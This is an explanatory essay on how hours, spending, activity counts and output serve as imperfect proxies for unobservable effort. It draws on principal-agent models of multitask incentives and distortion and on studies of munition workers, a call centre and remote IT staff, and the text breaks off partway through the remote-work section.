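# Measuring effort that cannot be observed: when hours, spending and activity counts mislead

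## Effort, and what is counted in its place

Measuring effort is an old problem in economics and the study of management. An employer wants to know whether staff work hard and carefully, and a regulator wants to know whether a company takes a duty seriously or only appears to. Neither can see effort directly, so they count something related to it, such as hours, money, staff or telephone calls. Outsiders now do the same to judge how much work AI companies put into preventing harm from their models. These counts can be a fair guide, but they sometimes rise while the work gets worse.

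### Time, intensity and direction

Effort is what someone puts into the task that another party cares about. It has three parts: time, intensity (care and concentration per hour) and direction (which task the hours go to). Psychologists divide it in much the same way. *Work Motivation* (2024), a text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, lists direction, intensity and persistence. So does *Work Effort* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2023), a review that pools 141 studies. Persistence is how long a person keeps going, which researchers often measure in hours.

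Leamer and Thornberg (2000), in *Effort and Wages*, write effort as intensity multiplied by hours, e = s × h, and include attentiveness in s. Suppose two reviewers are hired to find mistakes in a long technical document. The first works 40 hours at full care (s = 1) and supplies 40 units of effort. The second works 50 hours at 60 percent care (s = 0.6) and supplies 30. The second reviewer's timesheet shows a quarter more hours than the first's, although she supplied a quarter less effort. She would have needed to work at 80 percent care to match the first reviewer's effort in 50 hours.

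The comparison can change again depending on what the effort is directed at. If the first reviewer spent half his time correcting spelling when the client wanted the calculations checked, only 20 of his units went to the work the client wanted, but his timesheet would look the same.

Most of the research nonetheless uses hours, largely because the data are available. Julian Simon thought intensity the more interesting side of effort, but conceded that time is easier to discuss because more data exist on it. Hersch (1985) complained that models of labour supply let workers choose their hours but almost ignored how hard they worked in them. The omission can matter a good deal. *Intertemporal Substitution of Effort* examines a group of workers in Victorian County Durham whose wage rates changed for two weeks, for reasons outside their control. It compares how the change affected the men's attendance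 and their output per shift. Output per shift responded more, so counting only shifts would have missed the larger part of the response.

Effort also differs from skill. A veteran reviewer may find more mistakes in 20 units than a novice finds in 40. Van Iddekinge and colleagues cite an air traffic control simulation in which people who had learned the task could keep up their performance with less effort. A client who could judge the finished review perfectly would have little reason to ask about effort, but missed mistakes may take years to surface, if they surface at all.

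### Principal, agent and hidden action

Economists call the party that wants work done the principal and the party that does it the agent. The agent's effort is a hidden action because the agent knows how hard it worked, but the principal cannot observe this or cannot prove it to a court. *Contracts, principals, and agents*, a chapter of CORE's economics textbook, says a principal–agent problem requires that the two parties' interests conflict and that the contract not cover the thing they disagree about. An ordinary job meets both conditions. The employer sets the hours and the wage, and the worker then decides how much effort to put into each hour. Cameras would not fully solve this because, according to CORE, monitoring effort would require observing the worker's thoughts and intentions.

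Measuring results instead of effort helps only partly. Jason Collins gives the example of an employee, Erica, whose output equals her effort times her productivity, plus a random element that neither she nor the firm controls. Each unit of effort is worth $100 to the firm, so ten units yield $1,000 in an average week. In a week when bad luck costs $500, ten units yield only $500, the same as five units in an average week. Erica could therefore put in only five units and blame bad luck.

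In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) describes a repairman whose care determines how long a machine can be expected to run before it fails. The owner sees the breakdown and has to infer the repairman's care from it. Holmstrom thought full observation of such actions was generally impossible or too expensive, so the parties have to rely on "imperfect estimators of actions". A proxy is such an estimator, something countable that people use in place of effort. Holmstrom's model supports using proxies, because when the agent makes a single choice of effort, any extra information about that choice, however rough, can leave both sides better off. Most problems with proxies arise when the agent has more than one task.

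### Three kinds of proxy

An input measure counts the hours, staff, money or computing power that go into a task. A household that pays a gardener by the hour relies on one. Van Iddekinge and colleagues give several reasons why hours mislead even when they are recorded honestly. People can be at work for a long time without working hard, and slow workers need longer for the same job. A customer's order may force everyone to work overtime, and senior managers tend to work longer hours than junior ones regardless of how diligent they are. Their review therefore included studies of hours only when everyone in the sample had the same or a very similar job.

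An activity count records actions taken, such as the telephone calls a salesperson makes. It measures the work more directly than a timesheet does, but a salesperson can make many calls to people who will never buy. In *The Determinants of Work Effort*, Clark and Tomlinson give the example of an examiner who grades 20 exams in an hour while colleagues grade ten, and who may be working less hard than they are. The paper also says that in routine jobs the number of items processed can be a good indicator of effort. An activity count is less reliable the more one call or exam script can differ from the next.

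An output measure counts or grades results, which depend on luck and ability as well as effort. In CORE's example, the number of items a checkout clerk scans is easy to record but largely outside her control, because it depends on who comes into the shop. Another example is the star rating that passengers give Uber drivers, which the company uses as a substitute for measuring effort. A driver whose average falls below the city's minimum can lose access to their account.

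Effort and job performance are only loosely related in the studies pooled by Van Iddekinge and colleagues. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, measures of persistence correlated with performance at 0.29, measures of intensity at 0.25 and measures of direction at 0.24. Measures that combined several of these reached 0.37, which still leaves most of the differences in performance unexplained. Because a correlation is the same in both directions, performance is an equally imprecise guide for a manager trying to infer effort. Researchers have measured direction, the part of effort that hours miss most completely, less than the other parts, and only five samples in the review covered it.

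One way to measure effort is to ask people how hard they work. Clark and Tomlinson used a 1992 British survey that did this, and only 3 percent of full-time workers said they put in no more effort than their job required. The most common answer was "a lot" more. When the survey asked people to compare themselves with others, those who saw a difference tended to say that they did more work, which cannot be true of everyone. A principal therefore cannot rely much on an agent's own account of its effort, even if it is sincere.

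### Estimating effort and rewarding it

An observer may use a proxy only to estimate effort, while a principal may use it to set pay or to decide whom to promote, fund or punish. A proxy that is tolerable for estimating effort can still fail as a basis for those decisions.

Leamer and Thornberg examined whether American industries with expensive machinery get more effort out of their workers and pay higher wages for it. They acknowledged that they had no measure of intensity and used production workers' annual hours instead. They therefore had to assume that intensity does not fall so steeply with longer hours that hours stop tracking effort, an assumption that fails for the two reviewers above. As their theory predicted, industries with more machinery had longer hours and higher hourly wages. The assumption may be wrong, which would make this finding weaker than it looks. But factory workers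 in the 1960s could not have changed their hours in response to a study done decades later, so the study did not add to any error in the hours.

A principal who rewards a number changes the behaviour that produces it. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, shows how this happens with school tests in the United States. To compare this year's pupils with last year's, test-makers need questions whose difficulty they already know, so they reuse some of last year's, in many systems a fifth or more. This improves the test when nobody's career depends on the scores, but once officials judge teachers by them, teachers have a reason to drill pupils on last year's paper. Neal reports that scores on the test that counts typically rise after such a change, while scores on other tests of the same subject, on which little depends, often rise much more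 slowly or not at all. He cautions that this is not conclusive, since the two tests never cover exactly the same material. The pattern is still hard to explain if pupils had learned as much as the first test suggests.

A proxy is informative because it rises and falls with effort among people who have no particular reason to change it by other means. Rewarding the proxy gives them a reason, and there is often an easier way to raise the number than working harder. A correlation observed before the reward was introduced may therefore not hold afterward.

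*A General Test of Gaming* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) therefore proposes testing whether the correlation between a measure and the organisation's true goal drops after the measure takes effect. Data from a public-sector organisation were consistent with such a drop. *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures* (Sloof and Praag, 2015) applied the test to economic value added, a version of profit that deducts a charge for the capital a firm uses, and concluded that using it in pay contracts also encourages gaming. However, the test requires a separate measure of the true goal, and where that is easy to obtain, the principal hardly needs a proxy.

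A measure can remain useful even when the stakes are high. Applicants to American graduate schools spend time and money on coaching for the Graduate Record Exam, and Neal doubts that the coaching builds many lasting skills. But the exam can still rank applicants correctly if strong ones find the tricks no harder to learn than weak ones do. A graduate school wants to sort applicants only once, whereas a school system wants good teaching every day and loses some of it whenever teachers spend lesson time on test tricks.

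An observer who pays nobody can still do harm if the people being counted expect anything to follow from the count. A newspaper that ranks hospitals by some convenient number hands out no bonuses, but a hospital that loses patients because of its rank has a strong reason to work on the number.

### Saturation, substitution and relabelling

Proxies break down in three main ways.

- **Saturation:** the agent supplies more of the input, but the extra adds little or no useful work. A proofreader who stays until ten at night, too tired to notice errors, adds hours to the timesheet and nothing to the text.
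- **Substitution:** the agent supplies more of what the principal counts and less of what the principal does not. Factory workers on piece rates, who earn a fixed sum per item, may turn out more items of poorer quality.
- **Relabelling:** the count rises because the agent reports existing work or spending under another name. An office that renames its Monday meeting "staff training" can show more hours of training without teaching anyone anything.

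Saturation can happen without bad faith and can mislead an observer as easily as a principal. Relabelling doesn't change the work, so the principal mainly loses an accurate picture of it. Substitution is the most damaging of these, because the real work can get worse while the figures improve. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, trace it to a side effect of incentive pay, which encourages hard work but also affects how agents divide their attention among duties. They note that if an employer maintains quality through inspections, workers on piece rates may neglect or abuse the machines instead.

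Substitution and relabelling both arise from distortion, the gap between the actions that raise the proxy and those that advance the principal's real goal. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 passing answers from a statewide test to her geography classes to improve her own performance rating. Passing on the answers was a very efficient way to raise the proxy, but it taught the pupils nothing.

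Four questions help in assessing a proxy for effort: what the principal or observer wanted, what they counted, what depended on the count, and how anyone checked the effort independently. An independent check is a second measurement of the effort or its result that the agent did not produce and could not easily influence. For the school tests, officials wanted pupils to learn, they counted scores on one test, and teachers' ratings depended on those scores. The independent check was another test of the same subject that no teacher had a reason to drill for.

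## What the principal-agent models predict

In a principal–agent model, the principal offers a pay rule and the agent chooses the effort that suits it best under that rule. Economists solve for the rule that leaves the two parties best off. They used the early models, which had a single task, to work out which measurements the rule should use. In later models, which have several tasks, even a perfectly accurate measurement can do harm.

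### When a signal is worth using

Holmstrom gave a numerical example of a repairman whose effort keeps a machine running. The machine runs for an average time equal to his effort and earns the owner one unit of money per unit of time. The repairman dislikes both effort and risk. If the owner could see his effort, she would pay him a flat 0.25 and require an effort of 1. When she sees only how long the machine ran, she has to make his pay rise with the running time, and under the best such rule he chooses an effort of 0.5. A weighted measure of the two parties' welfare falls from 0.75 to 0.56.

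She could get more effort by making his pay depend more on running time. But running time is partly luck, and a man who dislikes risk wants extra pay for bearing it. A risk-neutral agent, who cares only about average pay, would not create this difficulty, and Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring such an agent's actions brings no gain. Autor (2003), in a set of MIT lecture notes titled *Monitoring, Measurement and Risk*, explains that the firm can rent such a worker his job for a fixed fee and let him keep everything he produces, which gives him reason to work as hard as the job is worth.

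Now suppose the machine also contains a part that the repairman does not look after. An owner who can find out which part failed should pay him more, for the same running time, if it was that one. Holmstrom generalised this into what economists call the informativeness principle: an extra signal is worth using if, and only if, it carries information about effort that output does not already carry. Write x for output, y for the extra signal and a for effort. The signal is worthless when the joint probability of x and y has the form

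f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a).

If effort affects the joint probability of output x and another measure y only through a factor h that contains x but not y, someone who knows x learns nothing more about effort from y. In every other case, some contract that uses both measures makes the principal and agent better off than the best contract that uses output alone.

Even a very rough signal of effort can help, because the principal can tie pay to it so weakly that the added risk to the agent is negligible compared with the gain in incentive. The principal can also save money by checking on the agent only after bad results, or at random.

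All this assumes that the signal costs nothing to collect. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (2014) points out that a principal who must pay for a more precise measure needs to know how large the benefit is, and Holmstrom's result shows only that a benefit exists. His proof also assumes that an agent with no reason to change its effort slightly has no reason to change it a lot. That fails if, say, an inspector's choice is between doing an inspection properly and skipping it. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) supplies a replacement condition that allows for such large changes, so the principle still holds in a modified form.

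### Several tasks, only one of them counted

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) described how his work moved from models narrowly focused on pay for performance to much broader ones, in which employees have several tasks. The single-task models implied that employers should use all information about performance, which made it puzzling that many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could easily measure output.

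In Holmstrom and Milgrom's answer, the tasks compete for the agent's attention. Suppose the principal can measure task 1 but not task 2. The best bonus on task 1 then has the same sign as

B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more work on tasks 1 and 2 is worth to the principal. C₁₂ is how much harder task 2 gets as the agent does more of task 1, and C₂₂ is how much harder it gets as the agent does more of task 2 itself. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of task 2 the agent gives up for each extra unit of task 1. The whole expression is the value of one more unit of measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the case for a bonus is stronger.

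An illustration with invented numbers applies this to working time. A worker chooses hours h and intensity i at a personal cost of (h² + i²)/2 + khi, where k is the extent to which long hours make it harder to concentrate. She already values each at 1, perhaps out of professional pride. The work is worth h + 2i to her employer, who can count only hours and pays a bonus b on them. She adds hours until the next one costs her 1 + b, and intensity until the next unit costs her 1:

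h + ki = 1 + b

i + kh = 1

The solution is h = (1 + b − k)/(1 − k²) and i = (1 − k − kb)/(1 − k²).

| k | Bonus on hours | Hours | Intensity | Value to employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1.875 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.094 | 0.344 | 1.781 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.769 | 0.769 | 2.308 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.099 | 0.670 | 2.440 |

With k at 0.6, the bonus raises hours by 75 percent and lowers the value of the work by 5 percent. An employer who looked only at timesheets would think the scheme a great success. With k at 0.3, the same bonus does some good. (The value in the table leaves out the bonus payment itself, which the employer can largely recover through a lower salary.)

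Each unit of bonus raises hours by 1/(1 − k²) and lowers intensity by k/(1 − k²). If an hour is worth v to the employer and a unit of intensity is worth w, each unit of bonus changes the value of the work by (v − kw)/(1 − k²). When k is below 1, rewarding hours therefore reduces that value if k exceeds v/w, which is one half in the example. This is again Holmstrom and Milgrom's expression, with C₁₂ equal to k and C₂₂ equal to 1.

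The bonus does harm only if the worker was already taking care without it, because otherwise there is no care to withdraw. The result also depends on adding hours and intensity, as the example does, whereas effort as defined earlier multiplies them. If the work were worth h × i, a small bonus would help even with k at 0.6, but a bonus of 0.3 would still do harm.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder renovating a house. The owner can check whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and without some of these the job is worth nothing to her. The builder will do a certain amount of work without extra reward and divide it as she asks. A bonus for finishing on time would lead him to focus only on speed, so the best contract is a fixed fee, even if he does not mind risk.

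Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite evidence from fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King, which then owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most a tenth of sales in royalties and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit incentive pay. In their account, a franchisee who owns the business has reason to protect its long-term value, whereas a manager with a large sales bonus would neglect it. They fitted the model to facts that other researchers had already published, so the example is suggestive but does not test the model.

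If a bonus would misdirect effort, an employer can change the job instead. She can give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another, or forbid the activities that compete for the worker's time.

### Distortion

In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) describes a performance measure by its risk and its distortion. Risk comes from luck and error in the measure, and distortion comes from the kinds of action that raise the measure.

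A little geometry makes distortion precise. Let the agent choose a list of actions a = (a₁, a₂, …) at a cost of |a|²/2, which is half the sum of their squares. The principal's value is f·a, meaning f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …, and the proxy is g·a. If the principal pays b per unit of the proxy, a risk-neutral agent chooses a = bg. The proxy thus fixes the direction of the agent's work, and the bonus controls only how much of it there is. The surplus, value minus cost, is

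b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2.

The surplus is greatest when b = f·g/|g|², where it equals |f|²cos²θ/2 and θ is the angle between f and g. A principal who could pay for value directly would get a = f and a surplus of |f|²/2. The best contract on the proxy therefore yields a fraction cos²θ of that surplus. The cosine is squared because, when the proxy is less aligned with value, each unit of work is worth less to the principal and she therefore pays for fewer units.

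If f = (1, 2) and g = (1, 0), care is worth twice as much as time, but the proxy counts only time. Then cos²θ is 1/5, and the best contract recovers 20 percent of the surplus. Measuring time more accurately would not change this. With a proxy that weighted time and care equally, g = (1, 1), the best contract would recover 90 percent, even if the proxy had a good deal of random error, because this agent is risk-neutral.

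Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, uses the same angle to describe science, medicine and education, where people compete on publication counts, patient numbers or test scores. At 90 degrees, working only for the proxy does nothing to advance the goal, and beyond 90 degrees it harms the goal. In Braganza's simulations, such a system tends to settle at a level of corruption that depends on this angle and on how much people want to do the job well for its own sake.

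Correlation alone can be a poor guide to whether a proxy is worth rewarding. Autor repeats an example from an earlier paper of Baker's with two equally likely situations. In one, a unit of effort adds 10 to value and 5 to the proxy, and in the other it adds 5 to value and 10 to the proxy. The two effects are perfectly negatively correlated, but the best bonus is still 0.8, not far below the best bonus of 1 for a perfect proxy. This is because effort raises both value and the proxy in either situation, and the principal wants effort on average. However, the agent works hardest in the second situation, where effort adds less value.

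### An observer who pays nothing

A journalist or researcher who only wants to estimate effort faces a simpler, statistical problem. Suppose that effort among comparable firms follows a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of firms lie between 40 and 60. A proxy measures effort with a random error whose standard deviation is also 10, and one firm's reading is 70. A reading that far above the mean is probably partly due to error. Because the two standard deviations are equal, the best estimate gives the reading and the mean equal weight, which puts the firm's effort at 60.

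A second reading of 70, with an error independent of the first, raises the estimate from 60 to 63.3, the average of 50, 70 and 70. If the second reading has the same error as the first, the estimate stays at 60. Holmstrom's condition also covers this case, since the second reading adds no information to the first.

Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, notes that independent noise would average out over 50 repetitions, so a principal could estimate effort accurately. Fifty independent readings averaging 70 would put the estimate at 69.6, but if all fifty shared one error, it would stay at 60. Shared errors are easy to miss. A firm's payroll and its organisation chart look like separate sources for how many inspectors it employs, but if the firm decides who counts as an inspector, a generous definition inflates both.

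A proxy can still be useful when firms exaggerate. If every firm adds 10 to its reading, an observer who knows this can subtract 10. The proxy is less informative if firms exaggerate by different amounts. Suppose they add 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, regardless of their true effort. An observer who sees a reading of 70 should then estimate effort at only 53.3, hardly more than they would have guessed without the reading.

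Published estimates, like the hospital rankings mentioned earlier, can also change behaviour. Suppose employers use them to judge ability and set future wages. Rodina shows that people then work hardest when everyone can see everyone's output, provided that output rises with effort, is a good sign of ability, and reveals more about ability when people work harder. The first two conditions alone do not guarantee this result.

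### Inputs or results

The main argument for paying by the hour is that it protects the agent from risk in output. If bad luck cuts an employee's weekly output by $500, the firm bears the loss when she is paid by the hour, but she bears it when her pay depends on output. At one extreme in Autor's description, paying a worker for sitting at his desk, whatever he produces, insures him fully but gives him no reason to produce anything. At the other, letting him keep all his output gives him the best incentive but no insurance. If the firm could observe effort and knew how much to ask for, paying for effort would provide both insurance and incentive, but hours at a desk are only part of effort.

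According to Khalil and Lawarree's *Input versus Output Monitoring* (1995), the principal does better to monitor inputs if she is the residual claimant (the party that keeps whatever is left after paying everyone else), and output if the agent is. By this rule, a factory owner who keeps the profit should monitor her workers' inputs, while a restaurant chain whose franchisees keep the profit should monitor their sales.

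If risk were the main consideration, performance pay should be weaker where results depend more on luck. Prendergast, in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002), observed that the evidence for this is weak. His explanation, as Autor summarises it, assumes that inputs are cheaper to monitor than outputs. Monitoring inputs works well when the principal knows what the agent should do, as when a chain opens another restaurant beside a motorway. A company that sends a sales representative abroad to develop a new line of business does not know what the representative should do, so it has to pay for results, although they are riskier. Input measures would then be least useful in new kinds of work, where outsiders can rarely tell which actions help. Apart from risk, some firms may also value long hours as a way to screen for committed workers.

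### How more monitoring can lower effort

The informativeness principle suggests that, with a single task, a principal can only gain from knowing more. Cowen and Glazer (1996), in *More monitoring can induce less effort*, found an exception that covers many everyday rewards, such as promotions and fellowships. It arises when the reward is all-or-nothing and goes to anyone whose observed performance clears a threshold. In their example, a student who wants to be sure of passing a one-question exam must learn everything. If the exam has many questions and a pass mark of 70 percent, learning 70 percent of the material is enough.

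How a student responds to a longer exam depends on how much she values passing. Suppose that learning a share m of the material takes effort equal to m²/2, and that passing is worth V to her in the same units. If the exam has one question, her chance of passing is m, and her best choice is to learn a share equal to V. If it has so many questions that it measures m exactly, she learns either the 70 percent needed to pass, which takes effort of 0.245, or nothing. A student with V = 0.9 therefore learns 90 percent for the short exam and 70 percent for the long one. With V = 0.5, the long exam raises learning from 50 to 70 percent. With V = 0.2, passing the long exam is not worth the effort, and learning falls from 20 percent to zero.

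Cowen and Glazer suggest that firms may therefore benefit from bringing in new managers, to whom even talented workers have to prove themselves again, and from checking at random instead of continuously. They also point out that Holmstrom allowed for their result when he noted that an informative signal may not help if the parties restrict themselves to certain simple kinds of contract, such as one with a pass mark. The result no longer applies if the reward rises steadily with performance.

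Monitoring can also lower effort when the principal does not know how able the agent is. In Lülfesmann (1998), *Partial Monitoring, Managerial Compensation, and the Internal Efficiency of the Firm*, a factory owner is present for only part of the week. She can enforce a minimum of effort but cannot prove shirking above it. Able workers can pass for less able ones and work less hard, so she has to pay them extra not to. This extra pay rises with the effort she asks of the less able. Monitoring reduces the extra pay but can also make it rise faster with each further unit of effort she asks for. She may then ask less of the less able than she would have without monitoring. The result holds for any finite number of ability levels but disappears when ability varies continuously.

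*Contractual contingencies and renegotiation* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) describes another case, in which an owner and a manager who may later renegotiate their contract both prefer to limit what the owner can monitor.

### Doubtful assumptions

Nearly all of these results require the principal to know quantities that are hard to measure. An employer who wants to apply the rule about k must know how much care an extra hour displaces and what that care is worth. If she could measure this well, she would be close to measuring intensity and would have less need to count hours. Outside observers usually know even less. The models are therefore more useful for understanding how a proxy can fail than for determining whether a particular one has.

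Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that pay rises in a straight line with the measure and that the agent chooses its effort only once. They had shown earlier that these two simplifications together give the same contract and the same effort as a model in which the agent can adjust its effort continuously. They thought the model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, where profit builds up from steady work, and acknowledged applying it more widely. Work whose failures take years to appear is far from meeting those conditions.

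Another weakness is the assumption that unpaid motivation is fixed. In the worked example, the worker values care at 1 whatever the employer does. A bonus on hours might persuade her that only hours matter, and the damage would then be greater than the table shows. She might instead take the bonus as a sign of appreciation and work more carefully. The algebra does not determine which response is more likely.

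The agents in these models also know from the start exactly how each action affects the proxy. Real workers may need time to discover the easy ways to raise a number, so a trial of a few weeks could make a new proxy look better than it will be after a few years.

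## Working hours and output in factories, call centres and home offices

In the worked example of a bonus on hours, the result depended on how much harder it is to concentrate when working long hours. Economists have estimated something close to this in workplaces that recorded hours and output separately. They could not observe intensity, but when the same people at the same machines produce less per hour, a drop in intensity is a likely reason.

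### Munition workers in 1916

When war broke out in 1914, the British government suspended its rules on working hours in plants that made war supplies. Weeks of 70 to 90 hours became common for men, and Sunday work returned. A year later the government appointed a committee to study the health and efficiency of munition workers, and its investigators compared hours with output. Pencavel (2014) re-examined their figures in *The Productivity of Working Hours*.

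His main data are 122 weekly observations from about a year in one large factory in the Midlands. They cover about 100 women and 56 men who worked on the metal bodies of fuzes, 40 women who milled screw threads and 15 youths who bored caps. Most munition workers earned piece rates, so the factory's wage sheets recorded what they produced. Hours worked exclude meals, absences, interruptions and time spent setting up. A group's average week ranged from 24 to 72.5 hours. The workers did not know that researchers would look at the records, so they had no reason to behave differently for the study.

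Up to 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Beyond that each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. If H is weekly hours, Pencavel's equation puts the gain in output over a 49-hour week at

126(H − 49) − 4.5(H − 49)²,

on an index that stands at roughly 6,200 at 49 hours. The table applies this equation and sets the 49-hour week to 100.

| Weekly hours | Hours (49 = 100) | Output (49 = 100) | Output per hour (49 = 100) |
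|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 86 | 86 | 100 |
| 49 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 56 | 114 | 111 | 97 |
| 63 | 129 | 114 | 89 |
| 70 | 143 | 111 | 77 |

A group working 70 hours produced about as much as it did working 56. Because of this saturation, someone who counted only hours would have wrongly concluded that it did a quarter more work. Counting hours would have worked for a move from 42 hours to 49, where output rose in proportion to hours. Employers seem to have made the same mistake. Pencavel quotes the economist John Hicks, who thought it had probably never occurred to most employers that they could shorten hours and keep the same output.

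Total hours also don't show how the week was arranged. Weeks with Sunday work yielded about 10 percent less than other weeks with the same number of hours. When Pencavel accounts for this, the estimated peak in output moves from 63 to 68 hours, so part of the apparent effect of long hours comes from losing the day off. The coefficients in his equation that includes Sunday work imply that a seven-day, 70-hour week would yield about a tenth more output than a 48-hour week with Sunday free, for 46 percent more hours. This contradicts his statement that the 48-hour week would yield slightly more.

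Pencavel's explanation is fatigue, but other causes may have contributed. Temporary shortages of raw material account for some of the variation in hours. If material also ran short during long weeks, output would have levelled off even if the workers were not tired. If shortages instead slowed the work in short weeks, the true effect of fatigue is larger than the table suggests. The figures also understate fatigue, since they leave out workers whom long hours had made too ill to work. Workers may have pushed themselves harder in wartime than they would have in peace. There are few observations at the longest hours, and Pencavel's more cautious conclusion is only that hours beyond 60 make little difference to output.

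Another set of his data shows no clear levelling off. It covers 43 women who cut shell forgings to length, an operation that one investigator called the hardest in shell-making. Their average weeks ranged from 25 to 63 hours, and output rose roughly in proportion to hours over the whole range. One possible reason is that most of them worked fewer than 49 hours. The comparison is also between different women, not between longer and shorter weeks of the same group. If the strongest women worked the longest hours, their strength could have hidden the effect of fatigue.

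Some of the harm from a long week may appear only later. *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (Pencavel, 2016), a follow-up paper on munition workers, finds that performance suffers after a long week that leaves too little time to recover. Someone who compared each week's hours only with that week's output would attribute the drop to the wrong week's hours.

### A Dutch call centre

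In *Working Hours and Productivity*, Collewet and Sauermann (2017) followed 332 agents who took calls from the customers of a mobile phone company in the Netherlands between 2008 and early 2010. Most worked part-time, and they averaged 4.6 hours a day on calls and under 18 hours a week. The planning department set each agent's daily hours from forecasts of demand, so the length of an agent's day had little to do with how energetic he or she felt. This allowed Collewet and Sauermann to compare each agent's longer and shorter days.

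When an agent's time on calls rose by 1 percent in a day, the number of calls rose by only about 0.9 percent. At that rate, an agent who spent six hours on calls instead of three would handle about 85 percent more calls. The shortfall in calls was slightly smaller when measured over a week, perhaps because agents rested overnight.

Both studies find that output per hour falls as hours grow, but it falls far more steeply among munition workers on long weeks. In weeks of 49 hours or more, 1 percent more hours brought them only about 0.17 percent more output. The length of the week is probably the main reason for the difference, since hardly any of the call centre's agents spent even 40 hours on calls. For munition workers on shorter weeks, Pencavel estimates that 1 percent more hours brought 1.0 percent more output, with a margin of error of about 0.17 either way. His data would also fit 0.9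 percent, so the studies do not conflict over moderate hours. A mild loss is easier to detect in the call centre's 33,000 working days than in Pencavel's 47 weekly averages.

Collewet and Sauermann, too, favour fatigue as the explanation. They found that longer hours reduced productivity more among agents in their first year, who handled 0.86 percent more calls when they worked 1 percent more hours, than among experienced agents, who handled 0.92 percent more. New staff may tire faster because the work is harder for them, or people who tire easily may leave within a year. Agents could volunteer to stay late when the centre was busy, and might have done so on their better days, which could have skewed the result. But the unscheduled extra hours were associated with slower work, and controlling for the schedule hardly changed the main result.

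Slower calls may also have been better. On longer days, slightly fewer customers called again within a week, and agents needed fewer outgoing calls to settle a problem. Some of the apparent loss in productivity could therefore be due to agents taking more care, which a count of calls does not measure.

The result also depends on how working time is defined. Collewet and Sauermann measured it by multiplying the number of calls by their average length, so an agent who happened to get several difficult callers would show both longer hours and slower work without being tired. When they used time at the workplace instead, including breaks and training, the number of calls rose almost exactly in proportion to hours. They consider that result misleading because breaks let agents recover and so hide the fatigue. Even so, an outsider with only attendance records would have had a good guide to the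 number of calls.

### Where hours are a fair guide

People in the factory and the call centre repeated one task all day and did not fully control its pace. The call centre's system connected the next waiting customer as soon as an agent finished, so finishing a call quickly did not give an agent a longer break. When hours are moderate, someone who does this kind of work for a tenth longer will usually produce about a tenth more.

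Using output to compare effort is safest between people with the same equipment. During the investigation, the women who cut shell forgings received new machines that clamped the shell more easily and made the cut automatically. Output per hour rose by about 18 percent, although the work demanded much less violent exertion. Hours worked would have understated the gain in output, while the higher output would have wrongly suggested that the women were working harder.

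Hours are less informative where people can be at work without working. Burda, Genadek and Hamermesh measured how much this happens in *Unemployment and Effort at Work*, using the American Time Use Survey, in which people describe everything they did on one day. From 2003 to 2012 the survey collected 35,548 usable diaries from employees who had spent time at their workplace that day. They were at work for 8 hours and 20 minutes on average and spent 34 minutes of it, nearly 7 percent, not working. Eating took up about half of the 34 minutes, and most of the rest was leisure.

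The 7 percent loss distorts comparisons because it is not the same for everyone. A third of the employees reported no time at work that was not spent working, and the others averaged just over 50 minutes, so two people with equal attendance can differ by an hour of work a day. Among the 85 percent of the sample who were at work for more than about six hours, longer days went with a larger share of time not spent working, so attendance overstates work most on the longest days. Burda and colleagues mention boredom and fatigue as possible reasons for the larger share.

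When unemployment was high, fewer employees reported any time at work spent not working, but those who did reported more of it. Fewer may have reported idle time because they feared losing their jobs. The longer idle time among the rest may mean that employers kept people on with too little to do, in which case it does not measure their willingness to work. On balance, the share of work time spent idle rose slightly with unemployment, although the rise is not quite statistically significant once Burda and colleagues control for occupation, industry, state and month.

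The diaries probably understate the problem. People may not remember or admit every pause, and they may have worked carelessly during an hour they recorded as work. On the other hand, the survey counts cleaning as time not working, although some cleaning is useful to the employer.

### Working from home

Software can record working hours more precisely than a diary can. *Work from Home & Productivity* (Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth, 2022) uses such records for more than 10,000 skilled employees of HCL Technologies, a large Indian IT services company, from April 2019 to August 2020. The company sent all of them home to work in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

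A program called Sapience ran on the employees' work devices. It counted time only when someone was actively using software the job required or was in a scheduled meeting, so eight hours at a desk might register as five. Output was the work completed as a percentage of a monthly target. A software engineer's work might be measured by the number of pieces of code finished, counting only those that met the company's and the client's standards. Supervisors had set the targets as part of the company's normal planning, and the company did not change them when people began working from home.

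Average recorded time rose from 5.1 to 7.0 hours per working day. After allowing for trends and for differences between employees and teams, Gibbs and colleagues put the increase at 1.6 to 2.1 hours. Output fell only slightly, from 100.8 to 100.3 percent of target. They estimate that output per hour fell by 8 to 19 percent, or by 25 to 28 percent when they use the logarithm of output per hour, which gives extreme cases less weight.

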